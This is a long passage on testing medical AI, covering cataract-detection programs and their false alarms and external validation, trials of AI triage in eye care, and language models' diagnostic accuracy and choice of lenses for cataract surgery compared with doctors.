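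The program can still be useful with a positive predictive value of 5%. In Beijing, someone looking for significant cataract would have to examine about 97 eyes to find one case without the program, but only about 21 of the eyes it flagged. Only about one in 700 of the eyes it cleared had the condition. Whether this is good enough depends, as at the screening camp, on how far people have to travel. A service would also have to count people rather than eyes, since anyone with either eye flagged would make the journey.

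The program scored lower on older people, the obvious group to screen for cataract. In the internal set, the AUROC was 0.966 for the full population but 0.933 for people aged 60 or over. In the external sets, it was between 0.887 and 0.917 for that age group. The scores were probably higher in the full populations because they included many younger people with clear lenses, who are easy to tell apart from people with dense cataracts. Most older people have some clouding, so among them the program has to separate the eyes with serious sight loss from the rest.

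### Hazy photographs and good eyesight

Tham and colleagues looked at all 178 false alarms in the internal set. In 10 of them, the photograph was fairly clear and the program was wrong. In the other 168, a cataract had made the photograph moderately or very hazy, and the program detected the haze. These counted as false alarms because the person's vision with glasses, measured on a letter chart, was better than the 6/18 cut-off.

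The 74-year-old woman would count as a false alarm of this kind if her photograph were hazy, although she may well have surgery under the NICE guideline. Tham and colleagues similarly defend the program, arguing that some of these referrals may not be mistakes because a dense cataract can impair contrast and night vision in someone who still reads the chart quite well. That is plausible, but nobody conducting the test asked the people with these 168 eyes about glare or driving, and Tham and colleagues accept that the question needs further study. Counting the false alarms as useful referrals would require evidence about what those people wanted and whether surgery helped them.

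Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. When Tham and colleagues counted any cataract with vision worse than 6/12, the program's AUROC in the internal set was 0.956, with a sensitivity of 91.5% and a specificity of 87.6%, all slightly lower than before. Haze is only loosely related to eyesight, so some hazy eyes will have vision better than the cut-off wherever it is set.

The opposite mistake was rarer. The program missed three of the 72 significant cataracts in the internal set, all of them early cataracts at the back of the lens. These were small but lay in the line of sight, so they impaired vision while leaving the photograph nearly clear. If this type of cataract is causing the woman's glare, the program might miss it. Tham and colleagues suggest that adding more such eyes to the training set could help, though a network has little to learn from a photograph with very little haze.

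All 178 eyes flagged in error had corrected vision better than 6/18, so a test with a letter chart and the right glasses would have cleared every one of them. Tham and colleagues argue against using the chart alone because measuring corrected vision takes time and trained staff, and because the chart also picks up people whose sight is poor for some other reason. They can't tell from their data how often the chart would pick up such people, because they excluded eyes with vision impaired by other diseases, such as macular degeneration, which damages the center of the retina. A service could also use the program first and then the chart. In the internal set, staff would then have had to measure vision in the 247 eyes that the program flagged instead of all 1,692.

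### How many cataract programs have been tested elsewhere

Few other cataract programs have had even this much testing. Tjokrovonco, Kartasasmita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence across the cataract care continuum*, reviewed studies published from the start of 2020 to July 2025 and classified each by the most demanding test in it. Their count covers AI for choosing artificial lenses and analyzing videos of surgery as well as for detecting cataracts. Of the 181 studies to which the classification applied:

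- 17 had no independent test, or an unclear one
- 123 had only internal testing, on data from the same source as the training data
- 33 had external testing, on data from another institution, population, country or device
- 6 had a prospective test at one center, meaning that researchers fixed the program first and then collected new patients' data
- 2 had a prospective test at several centers

So 41 of the 181, fewer than one in four, went beyond internal testing, and only eight tested a finished program on new patients. The true proportions may differ, because Tjokrovonco and colleagues could not obtain 122 of the reports they wanted, most of which looked eligible. Testing beyond the internal stage seems somewhat more common in eye care as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease*, a review of 270 studies, found that 95 included some validation on outside clinical data, in other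 places, on prospectively enrolled patients or in real use, though its categories differ slightly.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* sorts the evidence into five levels, from a technical demonstration at level 1 to routine use with evidence of benefit at level 5. It puts Tham and colleagues' program at level 3, for its tests in outside populations, and calls it the strongest evidence that a cataract detector works beyond the place where it was developed. A smartphone program that Janti and colleagues tested on patients in 2024 reaches level 4, with an accuracy of about 90%. That figure depends on how many of the patients had cataract, and the study did not report what happened to patients after referral. None of the cataract detectors in the review's evidence summary reaches level 5.

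Other programs also become less accurate outside their original data. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Image-Based Deep Learning for Cataract Diagnosis*, pooled 63 studies and found an average sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 98% for detecting cataract. On independent external data, these fell to 87% and 93%. In a group of 1,000 people, 20 of whom have a cataract, the first pair of figures implies about 19 correct alarms and 20 false ones, and the second implies about 17 correct and 69 false. The five-point drop in specificity more than triples the number of people referred unnecessarily.

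Even the external figures may overstate the programs' accuracy. Li and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high or unclear in how 34 of the 63 studies chose patients and in how 44 ran the program. Bias can enter at that second stage if, for example, researchers choose the operating point after seeing the correct answers. The pooled studies also differ widely in design, and some used stored images with no information about the patients' ages or how they came to have their eyes photographed.

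Other studies recruited people much as a clinic would meet them. One of the 63, a randomized trial at several hospitals published in 2019, enrolled 350 children under 14 and excluded those who already had a definite diagnosis. In another, Vasan and colleagues enrolled 1,407 patients aged 40 or over with vision below 6/12 in at least one eye. They recruited them after the vision test and just before an ophthalmologist saw them, which is when a clinic would use a cataract program if it used the letter chart first. Significant cataract is far more common among people who already see poorly than in the whole population, so each positive result is more likely to be right.

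### A silent run, then a randomized trial

A trial in diabetic macular edema tests an AI program at a similar point in the pathway. In this disease, fluid from damaged blood vessels makes the center of the retina swell. Screening services look for the swelling in ordinary photographs of the retina, but these are flat and show it only indirectly, so the services refer many people who don't have the disease. An OCT scan shows the swelling directly, so a program that reads OCT scans can serve as a second test for people with a suspicious photograph.

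HealthDay (2026) reported that Shuyi Zhang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and colleagues tested such a program in two stages. The first was a silent run in 603 patients with diabetes. In a silent run, the program reads patients' scans as they arrive, but its answers don't affect anyone's care. Researchers can therefore test it on the clinic's own scanners and patients, and find faults like the Moorfields model's trouble with community optometrists' scans, before those faults can put anyone at risk. In Zhang's silent run, the program had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 90.7%.

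They then ran a randomized trial at several centers with 276 patients whose photographs had suggested macular edema. They assigned each patient at random to one of two groups, which makes the groups similar in other respects, so a difference in results is probably due to the program. All 139 patients in the control group were referred to a specialist, as in standard practice. In the other group, the decision to refer also depended on the program's report on an OCT scan. About 30% of the patients in each group had the disease.

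The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| | With the program | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 137 | 139 |
| Referred | 54 | 139 |
| Referred and had macular edema | 41 | 43 |
| Referred without macular edema | 13 | 96 |
| Not referred but had macular edema | 0 | 0 |

The share of referrals that were needless fell from 69.1% to 24.1%. About three in four referrals in the program's group were therefore right, compared with one in 20 alarms in the Beijing cataract set. The specificity in the trial, 86.5%, was only modestly higher than the cataract program's 81.1%. The main difference was in the patients, because the photograph had already raised the proportion with disease to about 30%, rather than one in a hundred, before the OCT program was used.

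Zhang and colleagues also found that none of the 83 patients in the program's group who were not referred had macular edema. Checking these patients matters because examining only the people a program flags can't show how many cases the program missed. But there were only 41 cases, and a program that misses one in 14 would still have about a 5% chance of missing none of them, so the trial can't rule out a miss rate of a few percent.

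The comparison was also easy in one respect, because standard practice was to refer everyone with a suspicious photograph. That gives a specificity of zero by design, so almost any reasonable second test would have reduced needless referrals. The trial shows that adding an OCT scan and this program is better than adding nothing. It did not test whether the program does better than technicians at reading OCT scans, which matters for services that already have such technicians.

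Neither the silent run nor the trial measured whether patients kept more of their sight. A referral helps only if the patient goes, and another recent trial gives an idea of how often that happens. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (2026) comments on this randomized trial, in which Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested EyeFM, a general eye-care model that assists ophthalmologists. Ophthalmologists with EyeFM correctly diagnosed 92.2% of patients, against 75.4% for those without it, and made the correct referral decision for 92.2%, against 80.5%.

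At follow-up, 33.7% of patients in the EyeFM group had followed referral advice, compared with 20.2% in the other group. Even in the EyeFM group, about two-thirds of patients had not followed it. A reader study can't measure how many patients follow such advice, and a more accurate program may do little to raise that number if cost, distance or fear of an operation is what stops them.

### In daily use

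Unreadable photographs are one of the most common problems in routine screening. Tham and colleagues had excluded photographs with severe motion blur or too little light, and when an eye had several photographs, they kept the best one. A screening clinic still has to decide what to do with patients whose photographs are unreadable. Tham and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in Thailand's screening program for diabetic eye disease, where these patients were referred straight to a larger eye hospital. Many of those referrals may have been unnecessary.

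Cataract is a major cause of unreadable photographs. In Singapore's program, graders attributed 1,132 of the 2,543 unreadable photographs in 2019, or 44.5%, to clouding in the eye. Tham and colleagues propose using their software to refer such patients for a cataract assessment. When they tried it on 305 unreadable photographs in which graders suspected cataract, it flagged 301. However, the graders had not examined the lenses, and the set included no photographs that were unreadable for other reasons, so software that flagged every hazy picture would have done just as well.

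Some evidence from routine care is encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes a practice that used AI to sort patients with age-related macular degeneration by their risk of developing the "wet" form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and can quickly destroy central vision. Of the patients who later developed it, 87% were in the groups the program had labelled high-risk. The practice cut its total visits by 12% by seeing low-risk patients less often. The other 13% of new cases were outside the high-risk groups, and some of those patients may have waited longer for their next visit because of the program's label. Judging whether the reduction in visits was worthwhile would require knowing how late the practice found those cases and how much sight the patients had lost by then.

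Many clinicians who like the idea of such tools do not use them. *Artificial Intelligence and Eye Disease* cites Tappeiner's survey of ophthalmologists and trainees in Switzerland. More than 65% were willing to use AI for diagnosis, but no more than about 12% did. Only 6.6% said their institution had guidelines on AI, and 15.1% felt their education had prepared them well enough.

Use of AI can be low even where its developers and the doctors work in the same building, as at a clinic in Beijing. In November 2025, according to MDZ's *China puso a la inteligencia artificial al frente de una clínica oftalmológica*, the eye center at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital began introducing AI into nearly every stage of a patient's visit. *China crea una clínica oftalmológica gestionada por inteligencia artificial* (Piacente, 2026) describes a set of AI agents, programs that each handle one part of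 the work. One organizes the patient's symptoms and history before the consultation. Another sorts patients by urgency and helps choose tests, a third combines images and other data to support the diagnosis, and a fourth handles communication and follow-up. Doctors remained in charge of care.

The image-reading part did poorly at first with diseases such as glaucoma and macular degeneration. It had trained on almost 27,000 images of mixed quality with incomplete labels. Nield (2026) reported in *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* that the program's AUROC rose above 0.93 with 1,426 good, carefully labelled images from ophthalmologists. By the standard of a reader study, the program was now about as good as other leading systems.

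Staff used the AI tools often at the start of the project, but five months in, they used them in only 41 of the 1,113 examinations in a month, or 3.7%. The tools were slow and required too many clicks and too much typing. After the team simplified them, staff used them in 259 of 1,126 examinations the following month, or 23%.

Staff used the program on only 3.7% of patients, so its accuracy hardly mattered to the clinic's patients as a whole. If it could detect 95% of glaucoma cases and staff chose patients at random, it would flag only about 3.5% of the clinic's patients with glaucoma. Staff probably did not choose at random, which makes accuracy hard to measure from the clinic's records. The program would look worse than it is if doctors used it mainly for puzzling cases, and better if they used it on simple cases when they had time to spare.

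The recovery to 23% shows that reducing clicks can greatly increase use within a month, though staff still carried out more than three-quarters of examinations without the tools. The figures don't show whether patients did better when staff used the tools. The research team argued for judging such a clinic more by whether it changes how care works and improves health than by benchmark scores. Poschkamp, Ong and colleagues similarly argue that researchers in eye care still judge AI mostly by its diagnostic performance, and that its benefit depends on where it is used in the care pathway, such as whether a patient encounters the program or a person first.

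The Beijing team also found that doctors' corrections came too late to be useful if they took several weeks to reach the developers. The difference between how doctors and the image program work remained an unsolved problem. Doctors usually start from a complaint, such as blurred vision, and work toward a cause, while the program starts by checking a picture for disease.

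## Testing language models on diagnosis and treatment, alone and with doctors

A large language model works from a written account, so it can start from the patient's complaint, as doctors do. This lets researchers test it on a whole case, from the first symptoms to the choice of treatment. In the main comparisons, the best models give the right diagnosis more often than the doctors do, but doctors who can consult a model improve much less than that result would suggest.

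### From a written case to a recommendation

Given a text, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of writing. In the process, it learns medical facts and how case reports are usually structured. They then train it further on answers that people or automatic checks have rated.

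Suppose a doctor types in the case of the 74-year-old woman with the cloudy right lens and asks whether to refer her. If "refer" has a probability of 0.7 and "monitor" has 0.3 at the point where the software chooses between them, it will write "refer" in about seven runs out of ten. A setting called temperature, T, changes these odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of "refer" rises from 0.7 to 0.84. When T is close to zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token.

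Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In it, the model can list several diagnoses, compare each with the findings and discard some. The answer depends on this reasoning, so if the reasoning differs early on, the same case can end in a different recommendation.

Unlike an image program's output, a language model's written answer has no score on which to set an operating point. If the answer includes "80% sure", the model generated that figure the same way it generated the rest of the text, and somebody has to check whether answers with that label are right 80% of the time. To miss fewer cataracts, a clinic usually has to reword the prompt (the instructions it gives the model) and test the model again.

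A language model's referral rule is also harder to find than the written rule in Wu and colleagues' cataract program. It may come from the prompt. If the prompt contains no rule, the model gets one from the mixture of guidelines and habits in its training text, which could include both the NICE guideline and a 6/18 cut-off. But the model can take account of the woman's glare and her driving if someone has written them down.

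### A reasoning model and two emergency doctors

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested o1 in a series of experiments, published in *Science* as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026). Some experiments used case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and shorter written cases. The model did better on these than a large group of physicians, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026).

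Shah (2026) reported in *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* that, on one task, o1 earned a perfect score for explaining its reasoning and proposing next steps in 98% of cases, compared with 35% for physicians. Some of that gap may arise because doctors can reason well but write down only part of their reasoning, while a model produces a full explanation every time.

The emergency cases are a better test of practical use because the team took them from the hospital's records without tidying them up. o1 and two experienced physicians diagnosed each patient at several stages of the visit. SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* gives the share of correct diagnoses at two of those stages. According to Shah, both exact and close diagnoses counted as correct.

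| Stage | o1 | The two physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67% | 50% and 55% |
| Admission to hospital | 81% | 70% and 79% |

The model's lead was largest when the least information was available. By the time of admission, it was only two percentage points ahead of the better doctor. The comparison included only two doctors, so the result also depends heavily on who they were.

One patient had a blood clot in the lung and got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. o1 picked out a history of lupus in the patient's record. Lupus is an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and it turned out to explain why the patient got worse. The model's answer did not affect the patient's care, because the researchers ran the model on the records after the visit.

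Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told KIOS that o1 would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital. He and his colleagues called for trials in real patient care. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to treat such models as a source of second opinions until results from those trials are available.

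Naming the disease is also only part of triage, where staff mainly have to judge how long the patient can safely wait. SAN describes an earlier study in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT underestimated how serious the patient's condition was in 52% of cases. In one case, it told someone close to diabetic shock or respiratory failure to monitor their own condition instead of seeking immediate care. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. A hospital that wanted help with triage would still need to test separately how well a model judges urgency.

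According to M3 Global Research, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* that models also tend to settle on one diagnosis too early when several remain possible. They concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

### Making the model ask for the facts

Testing a model on a complete written case reveals little about whether it settles on a diagnosis too early. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Microsoft, describes 304 exercises, built from difficult NEJM cases, that release further facts only on request. Each exercise begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

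A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file. It releases a finding only if someone asks for it specifically, so an order for "blood work" is too vague to get the result of a complete blood count. At first the gatekeeper replied "not available" when the published case didn't mention a test. This revealed which lines of inquiry were off track, so the team had it generate a plausible result instead. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

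A third model marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's care would be much the same as with the right diagnosis. When Microsoft's own doctors independently marked 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the model on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those. The test also adds up the cost of every exercise, at $300 for each visit to the doctor plus the price of the tests, because ordering every scan on the list would otherwise be a winning strategy.

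Microsoft's own entry, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, instructs one language model to play five members of a medical panel. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, which should help keep the panel from settling on a diagnosis too early. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

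Nori and colleagues reported these results:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Orchestrator with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the advantage over doctors came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, working without the panel. At the cheaper setting, the panel mainly cut costs, matching o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

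The doctors' 20% came from 21 generalists who could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, or consult colleagues or specialists, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. Barring search engines was arguably reasonable, since the NEJM has published the answers, but a generalist faced with a rare disease would normally look things up or send the patient to someone who knew more. The models may have had an advantage, because their training text could have included the older cases. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases partly to check for this.

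Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reports that the peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and that this time the doctors could use textbooks and the internet. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the orchestrator correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 NEJM cases, compared with 36.1% for the doctors. On 325 cases drawn from emergency admissions, the orchestrator was right in 80.3% and the doctors in 46.8%.

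The orchestrator went from four times as accurate as the doctors to a little over twice as accurate. Access to references probably explains part of the change, though other differences between the two versions could have contributed. The gap on the NEJM cases was still very large, at 47 points. It was 34 points on the emergency cases, which matter more for ordinary hospitals. The doctors were again general physicians, who would refer many such patients in practice.

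Neither version of the NEJM test can show how the orchestrator would handle people with little or nothing wrong. Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds* lists the lack of healthy and mildly ill patients among the limits Microsoft acknowledged in 2025. A system that readily suspects puzzling diseases can score well when every patient has one. In general practice, the same system could send many people with a passing virus for scans. The Singapore cataract program had a similar problem in Beijing, where significant cataract was rare and most of the program's alarms were false.

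### What a written case leaves out

"No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Lapid. The stepwise test removes most of the summary, but not all of it. One exercise opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, low blood oxygen, shadows on his lung images and a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. Whoever wrote this opening had already decided that the country and the hematocrit were worth mentioning.

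The gatekeeper also replies in clinical language and never omits a medicine or an embarrassing detail, as real patients sometimes do. Taking a real history depends on the patient trusting the doctor enough to answer and the doctor noticing when an answer doesn't fit. The emergency records in the o1 study are closer to practice because they contain real, messy notes. But a nurse or doctor had already talked to the patient and decided what to write down, and o1 had no access to the patient's appearance, voice or scans.

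Eye examinations raise the same difficulty. Shining a torch at the pupils can reveal disease of the optic nerve or retina. If a health worker skips this test, the written case contains a cloudy lens, poor acuity and gradual sight loss, and almost any competent reader would conclude "cataract". A better language model would reach the same wrong answer from the same notes unless it asked about the pupils, and someone would still have to do the test.

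Tests on written cases therefore measure reasoning after much of the clinical work is done. They are useful for judging a model that gives second opinions, when a doctor has already taken the history and examined the patient, but they are weaker evidence about a model that would see patients first. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to test the orchestrator's ability to triage people in emergency waiting rooms, which is closer to seeing patients first.

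### Giving doctors the model

In the best-known early trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 diagnosed written cases only slightly better than doctors who could not. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2024) tested 50 doctors and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual references. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 76% and those without it about 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored over 90%, which suggests that doctors could have gained more from consulting it.

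The doctors had, or could have gotten, better answers from the chatbot, but they did not use enough of them. This may be partly because they had to work out their own questions, whereas the researchers had prepared a prompt for the test of the chatbot alone. Some doctors may also have discounted answers that conflicted with their own. Research on people working with AI in other fields has found similar shortfalls.

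A later trial of treatment choices had a different result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors five cases about what to do for the patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra thought. The scores measured agreement with experts' marking schemes, but the right treatment can also depend on what the patient wants.

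Both trials used a model from 2023. Tretow and colleagues have since pooled 42 studies, from research up to June 2026, that compared doctors with and without help from a language model. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) gives the overall effect on diagnostic accuracy as a Hedges' g of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, with a small correction for sample size.

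If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.22 means the average doctor with a model would score higher than about 59% of doctors without one, compared with 50% if the model had no effect. On a test where doctors' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gain would be a little over 3 points. The narrow confidence interval makes it unlikely that the average effect in these studies is zero, but the benefit varied widely by specialty and by model. Most of the studies were preprints or used simulated settings, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular clinic.

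Certified software does not necessarily do better. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, diagnostic support software that is built on a large language model and certified for clinical use. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarized the preprint reporting the trial. Eighty-two doctors at seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed difficult cases in rheumatology, the specialty for diseases of the joints and connective tissue. One group used Prof. Valmed and the other used conventional search tools.

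| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis before consulting the tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

In the trial, accuracy rose by half among doctors who used Prof. Valmed, but it rose just as much among doctors who looked things up in the usual way. Without this comparison group, the software would have seemed to cause the improvement. Many studies of new software measure doctors only before and after they use it, so the benefit of a second look can easily be mistaken for a benefit of the software.

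The share of wrong answers was almost the same in both groups, and the software saved nearly two minutes per case, which a clinic could spend on the patient. Yesil Science's conclusion that the software speeds up confident mistakes is therefore harsh. But the trial undercuts any claim that the software protects patients from misdiagnosis, since about two-thirds of the first diagnoses were still wrong. Kremer and colleagues also found signs that doctors relied on the software too much. The doctors who used it rated their support more highly than the other group rated theirs, although they were no more accurate.

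### Which lens, and how strong

Choosing an artificial lens for cataract surgery means choosing its type and then its power. A monofocal lens gives sharp sight at one distance, usually far away, so the patient wears glasses for reading. A trifocal lens covers three distances but can cause glare and halos. Either type can be toric, which means it also corrects astigmatism, blur caused by an unevenly curved cornea. The surgeon chooses the power, measured in diopters (D), so that the eye focuses where the patient wants.

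Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing GPT-4o in cataract surgery decision-making*, tested GPT-4o's choice of lens type for 74 patients who had already had surgery in Shanghai. The team gave GPT-4o a written summary of each patient's measurements, scans and medical history, and the patient's answers to a questionnaire about reading, driving and how strongly they wanted to avoid wearing glasses. GPT-4o then chose one of seven lens types for each patient, and thirteen surgeons chose for the same patients. Experts had decided in advance which type or types were acceptable for each patient.

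GPT-4o chose an acceptable lens for 37.8% of patients and the surgeons for 72.1%. When GPT-4o chose a plain monofocal lens, the simplest type, it was right 90% of the time. The published percentages imply that it chose this lens for only 10 of the 74 patients, while the surgeons chose it for 52%. GPT-4o chose the trifocal toric lens, its most complex choice, for 22 patients, and the lens was acceptable for two of them.

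GPT-4o picked a toric lens for 65% of patients, while the surgeons did so for 17%. Liu and colleagues suggest that it favored ambitious lenses to meet patients' requests and gave too little weight to caution. In one case it recommended a trifocal toric lens for a patient with marked astigmatism who hoped to do without glasses, and its orderly argument mentioned the risk of glare and halos. A doctor might find such an argument persuasive, but GPT-4o's trifocal toric choices were nearly always outside the acceptable range. A lens that can cause halos could be a poor choice for the woman who has already given up driving at night.

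The surgeons also disagreed with each other a great deal. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.19 among all 13 surgeons, 0.14 among those who did few operations, and 0.20 among those who did many. Given how often the surgeons as a group chose each lens, two of them would agree by chance on about 32% of patients, so a κ of 0.19 corresponds to agreement on roughly 45%. Between GPT-4o and the surgeons, κ was only 0.04.

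The surgeons could score 72% despite their low agreement because two surgeons can choose different lenses that are both acceptable. But the low agreement makes one surgeon's choice a poor reference standard for training or testing a program, since another surgeon would often have chosen differently. Liu and colleagues' list of acceptable lenses partly avoids this problem. However, the list drew partly on senior specialists' experience, which may have favored surgeons with similar habits.

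A choice of lens power is easier to grade, because doctors can measure the eye after the operation and compare the result with the target. Uyeda, Zhe and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Assessment of LLM Decision-Making for IOL Power Selection in Cataract Surgery*, gave GPT-5.2 the scans and measurements of 293 eyes that one surgeon in Utah had operated on. The surgeon had already chosen the lens model and the target, which are the decisions that depend most on the patient. The printouts also listed the powers that standard formulas recommended, and GPT-5.2 had to weigh these and choose a power.

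GPT-5.2 chose the same lens power as the surgeon in 158 eyes (54%). All patients received the lens their surgeon chose, so Uyeda and colleagues calculated how GPT-5.2's choices would have turned out, assuming that each diopter (D) of difference in lens power changes the eye's focus by 0.7 D. For example, if a 20.0 D lens left an eye at −0.25 D (slightly short-sighted), a 19.5 D lens would have left it at +0.10 D (slightly long-sighted).

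By this method, GPT-5.2's lenses missed the target by 0.45 D on average and the surgeon's by 0.35 D. This small overall difference comes entirely from the 135 eyes for which the lens choices differed, and among those eyes it averages roughly 0.2 D. The number of eyes within 0.5 D of the target, the usual standard for accuracy, did not differ significantly. The study excluded eyes with glaucoma, corneal disease or earlier corneal surgery, for which choosing a lens is often harder.

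GPT-5.2 did much better here than GPT-4o did in Shanghai, but choosing a lens power for a stated target is a narrower task than choosing a lens to suit a patient's life, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer model. When the team repeated the test on 100 eyes with the temperature set to 0, GPT-5.2 gave the same power for 96 of them, whereas GPT-4o's answers varied significantly between runs.

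The Utah study tested a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, the newest model named in any of these comparisons. The team ran it in January 2026 and published the results in September. Studies of doctors and language models usually come out at least that long after the models do, and o1 was well over a year old when its results appeared in *Science*. Newer models may well choose lenses better, but a surgeon who wants to use one has to rely on tests of an older model or run new tests.

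Uyeda and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to explain its choice for some of the eyes. It often chose the lens power that best matched a single formula, even when the other formulas gave different results. The surgeon looked for powers that several formulas agreed on and preferred to leave an eye slightly short-sighted rather than risk making it long-sighted. GPT-5.2 chose lenses that were 0.40 D weaker on average, which shifted its errors toward the long-sightedness the surgeon was trying to avoid.

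## What a correct diagnosis leaves undecided

GPT-5.2 could come close to a surgeon's choice of lens power because the surgeon had already set the target. To set it, the surgeon has to find out whether the patient would rather see far away or close up without glasses, which can't be learned by measuring the eye. Measurements also can't determine whether to operate at all. Even when an examiner or a program correctly identifies a cloudy lens, it may still be unclear whether this patient should have surgery.

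### How likely must a benefit be?

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the physicians Pauker and Kassirer with a 1975 formula for calculating how probable a disease must be before treating it does more good than harm.

Let p be the chance that a patient benefits from a treatment, B the gain to a patient who benefits and H the harm to one who does not. For cataract surgery, H covers the discomfort, the weeks of recovery and the chance of a complication. On average, treatment brings a gain of pB and a harm of (1 − p)H, while leaving the patient alone brings neither. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

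pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, and so

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If the gain is four times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so a patient can rate both on any scale she likes, and nobody has to compare her suffering with anyone else's.

In Pauker and Kassirer's version, p was the probability that the patient has the disease, because they had in mind doctors who must treat before they are sure. B was the gain from treating a sick person and H the harm from treating a healthy one. When an examiner can see the cataract, p is 1 and the original rule becomes "treat if treatment helps people with this disease more than it harms them", so the decision depends only on B. The remaining uncertainty is about whether surgery will work. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the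 presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, extended the method to treatments that sometimes fail.

### Two patients with the same cataract

Suppose the 74-year-old woman who gave up driving at night also has some retinal damage, so surgery has only a 30% chance of helping her. The usual chance is much higher, but such patients exist. NICE's *Appendix J Health economics* describes a trial by Naeim and colleagues (2007) in which 250 people with cataracts and a low predicted chance of better visual function were randomly assigned to surgery or watchful waiting.

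The woman badly wants to drive at night again, so she rates that gain at 9 and the harm of a useless operation at 1. A second patient, a man of her age, has the same cataract and the same 30% chance. He reads contentedly under a good lamp and would gain little from a clearer lens. He is also blind in his other eye, so a complication could leave him with no sight. He rates the gain and the harm at 1 each.

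| | Night driver | Contented reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that surgery helps | 30% | 30% |
| Gain if it helps (B) | 9 | 1 |
| Harm if it does not (H) | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment threshold | 10% | 50% |
| Average result of surgery | 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = +2.0 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 |

Surgery is right for the woman but not for the man, although both have the same 30% forecast. A program that compares the forecast with a fixed cut-off will be wrong about one of them, because a cut-off below 30% sends both to surgery and a cut-off above it sends neither. More training images would not help, since the forecast in this example is already correct.

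A sharper forecast would still help. If a program could identify the three patients in ten who will benefit, the man should have surgery if he is one of them, and the woman should not if she isn't. Their values lead to different choices only when the chance of benefit is between 10% and 50%, and sharper forecasts would leave fewer patients in that range. Current programs are far from this, as the Shanghai system's overly optimistic forecasts for very short-sighted patients showed.

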